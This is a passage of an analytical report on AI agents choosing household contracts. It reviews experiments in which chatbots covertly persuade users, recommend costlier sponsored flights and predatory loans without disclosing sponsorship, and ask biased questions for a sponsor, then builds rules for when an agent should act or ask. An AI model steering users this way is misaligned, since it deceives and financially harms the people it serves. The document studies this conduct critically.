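| The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
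| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The detection score is the average of these scores over the group.

Putting sponsored books first in the chat didn't significantly change the share of people who chose one, compared with search. Telling the model to persuade people nearly tripled that share, and the five models were about equally persuasive. Only 22% of the people in that group said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. Those who had noticed could usually name a book the chatbot was pushing, so the hard part was suspecting bias. People also rated the chatbots more highly than the search page, so good reviews wouldn't reveal the problem.

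The warning and labels helped people spot the promotion but didn't significantly reduce how often they chose a sponsored book. This fits the jar-of-coins experiment, where disclosure didn't make people discount the advice enough.

At the end, participants could keep their book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups, so the people the chatbot had persuaded didn't measurably value their books less. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. However, a choice between a book and a dollar is a crude measure of how much people value the book.

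This reassuring result carries over least well to household contracts. The sponsored books were on average as good as the others, and a reader can come to like a book because someone recommended it warmly. The Marlows can't come to like Offer B's electricity more than Offer A's, so if an agent talks them into B, they lose £11.75 a year however pleased they are. The finding about persuasion seems more likely to carry over, at least to contracts that need the family's approval. The Marlows have kept the final say over broadband, and an agent instructed to sell could influence that decision without their noticing.

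### When the agent makes the choice itself

The Marlows' agent can switch their energy contract without persuading anyone, so the risk there is that the model itself picks a worse offer. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with scripted customers and 23 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Each model played a flight-booking company's assistant, with instructions that suggested, but did not require, prioritising airlines that paid the company a commission. When the customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

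Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor. This gives the Marlows another reason not to let their agent read their bank transactions.

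Wu and colleagues then told the models that the company would earn a commission of 1%, 10% or 20%. The size of the commission had no consistent effect on what the models recommended, whereas under the scoring formula described earlier, a small commission can do only a little damage. Most models recommended the sponsored flight often to begin with, and did so less when it would hurt the customer more. Some already chose it so often that a larger commission could hardly have made a difference. Even so, halving an energy agent's commission might not halve the harm if its instructions still name the suppliers that pay.

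Instructing the models to act only for the customer made many of them more loyal, but few became completely loyal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini became less loyal, often recommending the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning became less likely to recommend it whichever side it was told to serve. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) reports that *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) varied the party that the agent works for and concluded that assigning a role can itself bias an agent towards sponsored options. A company that promises its agent "works for you" would therefore have to test whether instructing its particular model to do so has any effect.

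In another test, the customer asked to book with a specific airline that paid no commission. Grok 4.1 Fast always brought up a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so about 88% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops. But when models mentioned a sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus did not disclose it 98% of the time, although it was among the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight in the first test. A model that usually picks the better offer can still be poor at disclosing who pays.

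In the test closest to a household contract, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory loan 71% of the time when the loan was relevant to the customer's request.

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the models were following instructions, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best. The travel blog is right that the experiment doesn't show ChatGPT or Gemini steering people in ordinary use. But the point about price is weaker for electricity, where fixed tariffs differ mostly in price. And in a switching service, the company that writes the instructions may also earn the commission, and the experiment shows that it would need to write very little to steer the recommendation.

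Users may be able to protect themselves by asking for a comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and tried four requests that an ordinary customer could add. A short request for a table cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on the open-source models and to zero on OpenAI's. The Marlows could add this request to their mandate, where they currently ask only for the cheapest tariff the agent rejected. It may protect them less than it would someone chatting directly with a model, because the mandate passes through the company's software, and a company that wanted the commission could leave the request out.

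### Asking about the wrong things

An agent can also favour a sponsor through the questions it asks. Li tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and simulated shoppers. Each shopper had fixed preferences and chose between two products. One product was strong on one feature, the other was strong on a second, and the two were equal on a third. GPT-6 Sol asked the shopper one question about which of two features mattered more. A separate recommender, which didn't know who the sponsor was, then used the answer to pick a product.

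With a neutral question, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). This did not change when Li told GPT-6 Sol to remain helpful but mentioned that the platform would benefit from a sponsored sale. When Li instructed GPT-6 Sol to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, the sponsored share rose to 70%. Twelve of the 40 shoppers ended up with a worse product than after a neutral question, and none ended up with a better one.

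Suppose a broadband provider that pays commission offers fast uploads but raises its price every April. Its rival has slower uploads and a fixed price, and both supply the same router. The agent asks the Marlows whether they care more about upload speed or the router. They both work from home, so they truthfully choose upload speed, and the agent recommends the provider that pays commission. It never asks whether they want a fixed price, which might have mattered more to them than upload speed.

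A more careful recommender wouldn't solve this. The trick worked equally well when Li replaced the recommending model with a simple statistical program, because the missing information had never reached the program. Checking the recommendation against the conversation wouldn't necessarily help either. A judge model examined 20 of the biased cases and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, though it did catch the problem when Li asked it separately whether the question had covered the important trade-off.

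Li made up the preferences and explicitly ordered the bias, so the experiment shows what a company could do, but isn't evidence that any company does it. It's encouraging that the mild commercial hint had no effect, unlike in the flight experiment. But GPT-6 Sol was asking questions instead of choosing products, so we can't tell whether newer models favor users more or the task was less likely to produce bias. The method should carry over well to contracts, where an agent has to ask about things like electric cars and telephone support. The family might answer once and then be bound by the resulting contract for 18 months.

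### Offers the agent never compares

Which offers an agent lists can also bias its recommendation. Meta's Muse is the most prominent example of an agent whose list depends on commercial arrangements, although the evidence about its rules is uneven.

On Meta's earnings call of 21 October 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company would charge fees on transactions that Muse helps bring about, and that he expected businesses to pay them. Sunny K S, in *Meta's Muse AI*, reports that Meta intends to start earning money from Muse "somewhat sooner" than it usually does with new products, partly because of the computing costs. Muse can buy from all Shopify stores but not from Amazon, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta Muse partners with Shopify and gets blocked by Amazon*.

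What we know about how Muse picks merchants comes from a single file. Profound, which sells software for tracking how AI agents treat brands, says it extracted the file from Muse on 25 September. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants*, describes its contents:

- Muse should try to save the shopper money.
- It should discard products priced well above or well below the normal range.
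- By default, it should check no more than three merchants' sites on the open web, alongside a search of Meta's own catalogue.
- It is "imperative" that the top five results come from well-known merchants or websites.

Profound has a commercial interest in brands worrying about this, and it warns that the file may have changed. Its test of 50 shopping requests used one account and one retail category. On a typical request, the catalogue returned about 60 products from 30 merchants, while the browser visited three sites and found four products. Yet four of the six products that Muse usually showed came from the browser. The choice of those three sites therefore matters a great deal, but Neely (2026) points out in *Meta Muse shortlist rules compress discovery* that the reporting doesn't explain how Muse makes it.

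These rules would work badly for energy. If 20 suppliers sold to the Marlows and an agent checked three at random, it would have a 15% chance of including the cheapest. An agent that used a comparison site as one of its three would do much better, though it would miss whatever the site missed. Favouring well-known companies would tend to help the large suppliers, whose customers were mostly on expensive default tariffs when the CMA investigated. The filter on very low prices is easier to defend because, although it would sometimes reject the best deal, in 2021 it might have kept households away from some of the suppliers that were charging too little to survive.

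None of this shows that merchants can buy a place in Muse's top five. The reported rules favour well-known names, and a language model may do so even without them. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash on skincare recommendations and found that they recommended well-known brands every time when the products had the same specifications. Buyers struggle to judge the quality of skincare, so a famous name is a more useful sign of quality there than it is for electricity. Still, both the operator's rules and the model's own bias could put a small supplier with a cheap tariff at a disadvantage.

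Meta's fees could add a further bias. If Meta earned money from Muse only through businesses that had agreed to pay, it would have the same incentive to leave out the others as a commission-funded switching service has. According to the payments company Stripe, users approve the total of each purchase in the chat, but they couldn't tell from the total which merchants Muse had never checked.

Sellers can also shape the list of options an agent chooses from. Manic (2026) reports in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* that Walmart decides which of its products Muse can choose from, and that shoppers can't see how it ranks them. An energy supplier could similarly show agents its more expensive tariffs and keep the cheap ones for its call centre. The Australian site iSelect had a similar problem with its preferred retailers.

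The order of the list can also affect a model's choice, though it hardly affected people in Salvi's experiment. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) found that GPT-4o picked the first of two products in 56% of trials, although each product came first equally often. They also measured how much extra a model would pay for a product because it came first. This was at most 3.2% for models that respond strongly to price, and 14% for GPT-4o mini. On a £920.75 tariff, 3.2% would be £29, more than twice the difference between Offer A and Offer B.

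Agents that can browse a whole page may be less vulnerable. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that AI agents look at more listings than people do and that an item's rank affects them less. The agents are most likely to skip listings in the middle, but they skip fewer of them with more reasoning effort. An energy agent can avoid the problem by calculating costs in ordinary code.

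### What a supplier can gain from a line in its listing

Suppliers can try to influence an agent without paying the company that runs it, by adding a badge, a customer count or an expert's endorsement to a listing. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), by Allouah and colleagues, reports an experiment that varied what AI agents saw in a simulated store. The agents were less likely to buy a product with a "sponsored" tag and more likely to buy one that the platform endorsed. According to Findcraft, a vendor's website, the tag cut a product's chance of selection by 11% to 21% in the study, and an "overall pick" badge raised a 10% chance to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude and 43% with Gemini.

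Models are less likely to choose a listing labelled as sponsored, but they often favour a sponsor when their operator, the company that runs the agent, instructs them to. A supplier would therefore do better to pay the operator than to buy a clearly labelled advert. Unfortunately, households are also less likely to see a payment to the operator.

Buecheler and colleagues put a price on cues. They showed a model two equivalent products and added a sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The extra price is what the sentence is worth. Across seven models and more than 113,000 trials, some sentences turned out to be worth a lot and others almost nothing. The results for headphones on three of the models were:

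| Sentence in the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (rival: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |

In the third row, GPT-4o would pay 22% more for headphones when the listing mentioned the buyers who kept them instead of the buyers who returned them, even though both sentences give the same information.

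If the first figure in the table applied to energy, the claim that 10,000 customers had chosen a tariff could lead GPT-4o to accept one that cost £119 a year more than Offer A, leaving the Marlows worse off than if they hadn't switched. Even a fairly resistant model might be swayed when offers are close in price. Offer B costs 1.3% more than Offer A, which is less than the 1.8% price difference that the same claim offset for Claude Sonnet.

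Those conversions are only illustrations. Rewording the task moved some results by up to eight percentage points, and Buecheler and colleagues trust the rough size of an effect more than the exact figure. They tested simulated purchases of headphones and coffee machines, not services, and GPT-4o is an old model. A claim about popularity can be evidence about headphones, since it suggests that other people were satisfied, but it isn't useful for judging electricity, and an agent that calculates yearly costs in ordinary code won't be swayed by it. The danger is greater for broadband and insurance, where the agent has to judge quality partly from what providers write about themselves.

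Application forms can also influence an agent. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models that operated websites and found that design features meant to influence people, such as pre-selected options, strongly affected the models too. More reasoning changed which features worked but didn't remove the bias. It reduced the effect of pre-selected options mainly in the developers' flagship models. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) found that three decision models, which choose among fixed options without writing any text, were also susceptible, mostly to features that influence people without deliberate thought.

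This probably applies to contracts better than the results on headphones do. A supplier's form might have a box for boiler cover already ticked. If an agent picks the right tariff but leaves in boiler cover at £10 a month, the Marlows pay an extra £120 a year, which wipes out the saving from Offer A. Comparing tariffs in code wouldn't prevent this, because the mistake happens after the agent has chosen the tariff. The agent needs to check the final order against the quote before sending it.

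An agent can also reveal how much its user would pay. In simulated headphone sales in *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a model estimated what a shopper would pay using only the behavior of the shopper's agent, and its estimates rose almost one for one with the true figure.

### Assistants that don't push for a sale

Without instructions to sell, general assistants seem to do very little selling. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) searched an archive of real conversations with OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to o1 for people asking what to buy. Of 279 first replies, 63 contained a phrase such as "recommend" or "best option", and none contained a phrase that moved the user towards a purchase, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". Among 56 people who explicitly said they wanted to buy something, none received a phrase that moved them towards a purchase.

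Newer models looked similar. Tannenbaum examined GPT-5.4's answers to 383 shopping prompts written to monitor brands. None of the answers to requests for a recommendation contained phrases of this kind, but about 10% of answers did when the prompt itself used words like "buy" or "book". Tannenbaum works for a company that monitors how AI assistants present brands, and reports elsewhere on a specialised sales agent, which gives Tannenbaum an interest in finding that ordinary assistants sell badly. The study also counted words rather than purchases, and an assistant can talk someone into a product without mentioning a cart, as the chatbots in the book experiment presumably did.

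The two findings are compatible, because Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to persuade people, while Tannenbaum mostly studied assistants without such instructions. Tannenbaum also ran a small pilot with GPT-5-nano and five invented shopping scenarios. The model proposed a concrete next step in all five when told to act as a responsible sales representative, but in only two when acting as a general assistant. It clearly picked the right product in three of the five either way, so the sales instructions made it pushier but no better at choosing. Five scenarios are too few to establish a rate, but the direction matches the larger experiments. The main commercial pressure seems to come from the operator's instructions, which is better for households than a model that sells by default, provided someone outside the company can check those instructions.

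Tannenbaum argues that an assistant's reluctance to sell is often good. This is usually true for one-off purchases, since someone who doesn't buy headphones keeps their money. But when a household doesn't switch contracts, the old one continues, usually at a higher price. If an assistant explains Offer A perfectly but does nothing more, the delay costs the Marlows £101.75 a year from when their exit fee lapses until one of them acts on the advice.

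## A rule for when to act, ask or leave the contract alone

An agent that switches the Marlows without asking avoids the delay of only giving advice, but it may put them on a contract they don't want. *Agentic AI and consumers* expects agents to judge when to act and when to seek confirmation, but doesn't explain how. One way is to compare the expected value of each choice, which is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

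### When acting beats leaving

Let p be the probability that a switch suits the user, meaning that they would want it if they knew all the relevant facts. Let G be what they gain if it does suit them and L what they lose if it doesn't. Leaving the contract alone is worth zero. Switching is worth pG − (1 − p)L, which is above zero when:

p > L ÷ (G + L)

Offer A would save the Marlows £51.75 after their £50 exit fee, so G is £51.75. Suppose they have ordered an electric car and will soon need a night tariff instead. They would have wasted the £50 fee, and undoing the switch might take £30 worth of their time, so L is £80. The threshold is 80 ÷ 131.75, or about 0.61. The agent should leave the contract alone unless it is at least 61% sure that Offer A suits them. (The Marlows' £60 minimum saving forbids this switch anyway. The rule applies only to switches that the mandate allows, but the numbers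 show how it works.)

The idea of a threshold comes from Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, built an email assistant called LookOut that read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment.

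The threshold changes with circumstances. An unwanted calendar window annoyed LookOut's users more when they were concentrating on something else, so LookOut needed a higher probability that they wanted one before opening it. Users could also set their own thresholds, and Horvitz points out that doing this implicitly puts a value on the outcomes. If the Marlows tell their agent to switch only when the switch is at least 95% likely to be good, they are treating a bad switch as 19 times worse than missing a good one.

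### When acting beats asking

Asking has a cost, c, because the user has to read the message and think about it. It also works only if they reply. Let r be the probability of a reply, and assume that people who reply judge correctly and that the agent does nothing if it hears nothing. Asking is then worth rpG − c, and acting beats asking when:

(1 − r)pG + c > (1 − p)L

The left side is the loss caused by asking, including the savings missed by people who would have benefited but never replied. The right side is the harm that asking prevents.

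If asking takes £2 worth of the Marlows' time and they always reply, the agent should switch them to Offer A without asking only if it is at least about 98% sure. It should ask if it is between about 4% and 98% sure, and leave the contract alone if it is less sure than that. If there is only a 30% chance of a reply, the threshold for switching without asking falls to about 67%, and the threshold for asking rises to about 13%.

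The 98% threshold assumes that people judge correctly, but it would change little if they often made mistakes. Yan's participants approved about 40% of the overreaching actions when they decided on every action. If the Marlows approved unsuitable switches that often, the threshold would fall only to about 96%.

The reply rate matters much more, and the company that runs the agent can influence it. A company that sends dull emails at bad times will get few replies, and the formula then makes it easier to justify switching people without asking. The agent should therefore use a reply rate measured with clear, well-timed requests. Ofgem's field trials of switching offers give some evidence of what rate is achievable.

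### What silence might mean

The formula assumes that the switch is equally likely to suit people who reply and people who don't. This is its weakest point, since someone may ignore a message because they don't want the switch.

Suppose an agent could offer A to 100 households like the Marlows. The switch suits 70 of them, and 30 of the 100 would reply if asked. If the others don't reply only because of inattention, the switch suits 21 of the 30 that do. Asking everyone then produces £886.75 after the cost of the messages, while switching everyone without asking produces £1,222.50.

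Now suppose all 30 households the switch doesn't suit are among the silent ones. Everyone who replies says yes, so asking produces £1,352.50, while switching everyone still produces £1,222.50. The reply rate and the share of households that benefit haven't changed, but asking is now the better policy. An agent can't tell which situation it is in from the reply rate alone. Its maker would have to contact some of the silent households another way to find out what they wanted.

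LookOut, a calendar assistant, treated silence as a sign that the user was busy or uninterested, so it waited for a while, apologised and disappeared. That was sensible because users could open the calendar themselves with a click. But a household that ignores a message about its energy contract may go on overpaying for months.

The rule also gives no weight to the right to decide for oneself. An agent following the formula would always act if it were certain that a switch suited the Marlows, because asking could only waste their time. But the Marlows want a say over their broadband even if the agent would choose correctly. They could add a penalty to the formula for every switch made without their approval, but a large enough saving would outweigh it, whereas a firm limit in the mandate would apply however large the saving.

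*Agentic AI and consumers* warns that users who keep delegating may become less able to notice errors. The formula treats each switch separately, so it doesn't account for the possibility that ten years of unannounced switches would leave the Marlows unable to judge the next one.

### Notice with veto as a fourth choice

The agent could also send the Marlows a notice and switch them unless they object, as auto-switching services typically did. Suppose that 30% of people object in time if the switch doesn't suit them, and that nobody objects to a switch that does. Reading the notice takes £2 worth of the user's time, the same as for asking. The table shows the average value of each choice for Offer A, assuming a 30% reply rate when the agent asks.

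| Chance that the switch suits them | Leave | Ask | Notice with veto | Switch without notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £0 | −£0.45 | −£47.23 | −£66.83 |
| 50% | £0 | £5.76 | −£4.13 | −£14.13 |
| 80% | £0 | £10.42 | £28.20 | £25.40 |
| 95% | £0 | £12.75 | £44.36 | £45.16 |

The agent should leave the contract alone below about 13%, ask between 13% and 61%, give notice between 61% and 92%, and switch without notice only above 92%. Asking and giving notice lead to the same result for everyone who responds, so the choice between them depends on what should happen to people who don't. If the agent gives notice and hears nothing, it switches the contract, whereas if it asks and hears nothing, it leaves the contract alone. The boundary between asking and giving notice is therefore 61%, the point above which switching is better than leaving the contract alone.

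Notice with veto is therefore just as vulnerable to misreading silence. If all 30 unsuited households in the earlier example ignored the notice, this approach would produce £330 less than asking.

The deadline has to come before the agent does anything that the user can't easily reverse. A long deadline costs money if the household is overpaying in the meantime. Once the Marlows' exit fee has lapsed, each day's delay in moving to Offer A costs them 28p, so a 14-day notice period costs about £3.90. The agent knows when the fee will lapse, so it can avoid most of this cost by sending the notice 14 days earlier. It shouldn't send notices about trivial savings, because people who get too many will stop reading them and lose their chance to object.

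### Cooling-off periods and exit fees

The loss from a bad switch depends largely on how easily the user can get out of it. British consumers can usually cancel a service contract within 14 days of entering it, under 2013 regulations cited in Ofgem's *Supplier Guaranteed Standards of Performance* (2018). During that time, the Marlows could leave Offer A without paying its exit fee.

Cancelling doesn't necessarily restore the Marlows' old contract. Energy suppliers must now complete a switch within five working days, and Energy UK's *Energy Switch Guarantee members’ compliance with key commitments* (2026) reports that the suppliers in its scheme did so for 99.66% of switches between July and September 2025. The Marlows' supply would therefore normally have moved before the cooling-off period ended. They would need a second switch to go back, and their old tariff might no longer be on sale.

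After the 14 days, the new contract's exit fee counts towards the loss. *Exit fees*, from the price-comparison site Uswitch, lists July 2026 fees ranging from nothing at Utilita and 100Green to £100 per fuel at Ecotricity and on some other suppliers' deals, so a household with both gas and electricity could pay £200 to leave. If Offer A charged £50 and the Marlows discovered the problem too late to cancel, L would rise from £80 to £130 and the threshold for acting from 61% to about 72%. They could also keep the unsuitable contract until it ended, so L is the lower of the cost of leaving and the cost of staying.

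Waiting until the old contract's fee lapses increases the gain to £101.75 and removes the wasted £50 from the loss. Even if leaving Offer A later cost £50 and took £30 worth of the family's time, the threshold would be only 44%.

The agent shouldn't rely on the contract alone for these facts. Ofgem's *British Gas pays out £2.65 million over invalid exit fees and overcharging* describes how British Gas sent 2.5 million customers terms that wrongly included exit fees for the last 49 days of a fixed deal. It charged 1,698 of them a total of £64,968. An agent that believed those terms would have delayed switches that were free to make. The agent also needs to know the regulator's rule and challenge a supplier that breaks it.

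### Mistaken transfers

Sometimes a supplier switches a household that never agreed to it. Ofgem's 2018 paper lists causes including forgery, mis-selling and failure to act on a cancellation. In other cases, a customer asks to switch, but the supplier identifies the wrong meter and switches somebody else's supply.

Ofgem's *Erroneous Transfers Policy Issue Paper* (2016) put erroneous transfers at about 0.5% of household energy switches. The rate may be lower now, because Ofgem expected its later reforms to correct much of the faulty data that caused them.

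The new supplier must pay the customer £40 for a mistaken switch, according to Ofgem's *Get compensation for problems switching energy suppliers*, and the old one has 21 working days to take the customer back. If the two suppliers take more than 20 working days to agree whether the switch was valid, each owes the customer £40. Ofgem raised these payments from £30 in January 2025. The new supplier must pay even if it corrects the mistake, according to Ofgem's *Supplier Guaranteed Standards of Performance for Switching* (2020), but customers can't claim if the supplier has gone out of business.

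The payment may not cover the harm. In Ofgem's *Unreliable Switching Research* (2017), people who were switched by mistake suffered the most distress, including anxiety about their supply and bills. Some people whose switches had failed spent up to a year chasing suppliers. Even so, if a mistaken transfer did £200 of harm, a 0.5% chance of one would add only £1 to the expected cost of a switch, which is too little to change most decisions.

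But the formula counts only the user's losses, and a wrong meter number usually harms a neighbour. Asking the Marlows to approve Offer A wouldn't help unless they checked the number. The agent should compare the meter number with a recent bill before every application, however sure it is about the tariff. It should also check that any veto or cancellation has reached the supplier, since a lost cancellation can also cause a mistaken transfer.

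A broadband switch can't go ahead until the new provider matches the customer's details to the old provider's records. ISPreview's *Ofcom Probes Deeper into Flaws of New UK Broadband Switching Process* (2025) reported that only about 64% of requests were matching in January 2025, although some of the rest succeeded after corrections. A failed match delays the switch, which does little harm if the old connection stays on but could do much more if the agent has already cancelled the old contract separately. Both adults in the Marlow family work from home, so a few days without broadband could easily cost them more than a year's saving.

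### Losses that cancellation doesn't undo

Some applications stay on the user's credit record even if the user cancels straight away. A provider may run a credit check that other lenders can see, and several checks in a short time can count against the applicant. An agent that applies to three companies to see which accepts the family could therefore harm their credit record before they sign a contract.

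Switching health insurance carries a bigger risk. A new insurer may refuse to cover conditions that developed under the old policy. If the user cancels the new policy during the cooling-off period, they get the premium back, but this doesn't restore their old cover. The old insurer may take them back only after reviewing their medical history again.

Averages can mislead an agent when it switches home insurance. Suppose the Marlows pay £300 a year for their policy and the agent accidentally leaves a one-day gap between the old policy and the new one. The insurer charges about 82p for a day's cover, so the average loss from the gap is probably less than that. But few families would knowingly leave their house uninsured overnight to save a few pounds. People buy insurance because they are willing to pay a little more than the average loss to avoid the risk of a ruinous one. An agent that values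 cover at its average payout will underestimate L, and could even conclude that the family shouldn't have insurance.

### How often to consult the user

An agent also needs to know whether the family's circumstances or preferences have changed. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) works out how often a robo-adviser should ask its client about such changes.

In the model, the robo-adviser can always observe the state of the market but learns about the client's personal tolerance for risk only when it asks. Between consultations it manages the portfolio alone, so it can miss a change such as a drop in the client's income. Asking more often reduces that problem, but recent returns bias clients' answers. Clients exaggerate their caution after a bad month and understate it after a good one. Good and bad months partly cancel out over a longer period, so answers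 are less biased when the robo-adviser asks less often.

For consultations every n months, the average error in the robo-adviser's estimate of the client's risk tolerance is approximately:

Error = 0.8 × [(b ÷ √n) × (1 − k) + √(b² ÷ n + s²) × k], where k = q(n − 1) ÷ 2

Here b is the strength of the bias multiplied by the market's monthly volatility, q is the monthly chance that the client's circumstances change, and s is the typical size of a change. The first part is the error when nothing has changed since the last consultation, and the second is the error when something has.

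Capponi and colleagues illustrate the model with a 5% monthly chance of a change, s of 0.64 and several strengths of bias. For one of these strengths, b is about 0.23, and the formula gives an error of about 18% for monthly consultations, 12% for consultations every four months and 18% for yearly ones. The best interval is longer when clients' answers are more biased or the market is more volatile, and shorter when circumstances change more often or by more. The robo-adviser should ask all the time if answers have no bias, and only at the start if circumstances never change.

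Capponi and colleagues support the model by citing Wealthfront, which let clients change their risk score once a month and encouraged anyone who tried to change it more than three times a year to find another manager. Wealthfront may have wanted to avoid demanding clients, so this is weak evidence that the limit helped clients. The model also leaves out the effort of answering and the chance that the client won't reply. And it treats fear after a market fall as a bias to filter out, when a client might reasonably have changed their mind about how much risk to take with their own money.

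The trade-off probably applies to household contracts too, but the four-month figure shouldn't be applied to them, because nobody has measured the equivalent numbers. Someone asked just after a frightening winter bill may choose a long fixed deal that they would reject in June. Capponi and colleagues expect consultations triggered by market events to make the bias worse, which suggests that the Marlows' agent should ask about their preferences at a fixed time each year and when something changes at home, such as a new car or a child moving out, rather than whenever energy prices are in the news. In a later model, *Predictable Forward Performance Processes* (2021), the client gives the robo-adviser a schedule of consultations when opening the account, and a mandate could include one too.

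### The rule applied to six kinds of contract

The gains and losses in the table below are invented, but their relative sizes are realistic enough to show how the right choice differs between contracts. The table assumes that each message costs £2 and that 30% of people respond to a request or object to an unsuitable switch. The energy row uses Offer A after the old exit fee has lapsed.

For health insurance and pensions, the thresholds are so high that the main problem is whether the agent's confidence is accurate. Suppose it is 99% sure that a pension transfer suits someone. Using the figures in the table, acting appears to gain £295 on average. But if the agent is right only 95% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, acting loses £525 on average. Few agents could show that they can reliably distinguish 95% from 99% for decisions this rare, so they should ask even where the formula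 would allow notice. If nobody replies, they should ask again. A pension transfer can also be impossible to reverse, and some older pensions include guarantees that a new provider won't match.

Instant-access savings are at the other extreme, because the user can usually move the money back. The low thresholds apply only if the new account is in the user's own name and the balance stays within the £120,000 protection limit. A fixed-term account would need a much larger L, because it locks the money away.

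| Contract | Gain if it suits | Loss if it doesn't | Notice beats asking above | No notice beats notice above | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | £101.75 | £80: new exit fee and time spent undoing the switch | 44% | 92% | Notice with veto |
| Broadband | £60 | £200: lost connection or a long unsuitable contract | 77% | 97% | Ask, especially if anyone works from home |
| Home insurance | £80 | £1,000: missing cover, allowing for how serious a large claim would be | 93% | 99.3% | Ask, and leave no gap between policies |
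| Health insurance | £200 | £5,000: treatment that the new policy excludes | 96% | 99.9% | Ask, and have the user check the medical answers |
| Instant-access savings | £50 | £20: lost interest and time spent moving the money back | 29% | 67% | Switch and report it, if the mandate allows |
| Pension | £500 | £20,000: lost guarantees or higher charges over many years | 98% | 99.97% | Ask, after the user has taken professional advice |

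## What happens when people must confirm, and when they need not

How much an agent loses by asking first depends on how many people answer, and the figures for the Marlows are based on an assumed response rate of 30%. The best evidence on household energy is in Ofgem (2019), which reports the results of five field trials where Ofgem invited customers to switch and counted how many did.

### Ofgem's letters

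The customers came from three suppliers and had all been on a default tariff for at least three years. Ofgem left out homes with smart or prepayment meters, households that received the Warm Home Discount, and people who had told their supplier not to send them marketing. We can therefore learn little from the trials about some of the poorest customers or those who most dislike being contacted.

Over about seven weeks, each customer received three letters. The first announced an exclusive deal and explained how to stop their current supplier from passing their details to energyhelpline, a price-comparison service that Ofgem had hired. The second named the new supplier and gave the customer's projected saving and a deadline. The third was a reminder. Energyhelpline had found the deal through an auction open only to suppliers that Citizens Advice rated at least 2.5 stars for service. It already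 had each customer's tariff and yearly energy use, so customers who wanted to switch had to give only their name and postcode, online or by phone. The control groups received none of these letters.

Ofgem varied who sent the letters in the first trial. In the two largest trials, it also tested letters that stated the saving available on the open market without naming an exclusive tariff.

| Trial and type of letter | Switched | Switched in the control group |
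|---|---|---|
| Spring 2018, in the supplier's name | 26.9% | 2.6% |
| Spring 2018, in Ofgem's name | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| Autumn 2018, with an exclusive tariff | 24% | 3.5% |
| Autumn 2018, without one | 17.5% | 3.5% |
| Early 2019, with an exclusive tariff | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Early 2019, without one | 24.5% | 4.5% |
| Autumn 2018, tariff from a small or medium supplier | 19% | 4% |
| Autumn 2018, second attempt with people who hadn't switched in spring | 14% | 2% |

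"Switched" here means the customer asked to change supplier or asked their existing supplier for a different tariff. Ofgem didn't check whether the change went through.

In Ofgem's first collective switch trial, 22.4% of customers switched across all versions of the letters, according to *Active Choice Collective Switch* (2018). The customers had been with the same supplier for six and a half years on average. Those who switched saved an average of £298 a year, not counting people who went directly to a new supplier. In an earlier trial, Ofgem sent a single letter listing three cheaper tariffs, and only 2.9% of customers changed supplier, compared with 1% of controls. Littlechild (2019) describes both trials in *Ofgem's collective switching trial and possible application in New Zealand*. Their measures differ slightly, but the gap is so large that the way Ofgem asked must have mattered a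 great deal. A 3% response to one dull email therefore doesn't show that a company's customers don't want to switch.

Much of the improvement probably came from doing the work for the customer beforehand, which an AI agent can also do. The telephone may have helped too. In every trial, at least two-thirds of the people who switched through energyhelpline did so by phone, and in the first trial people over 75 made 24% of those switches. An agent that asks for approval only through an app could easily miss such customers.

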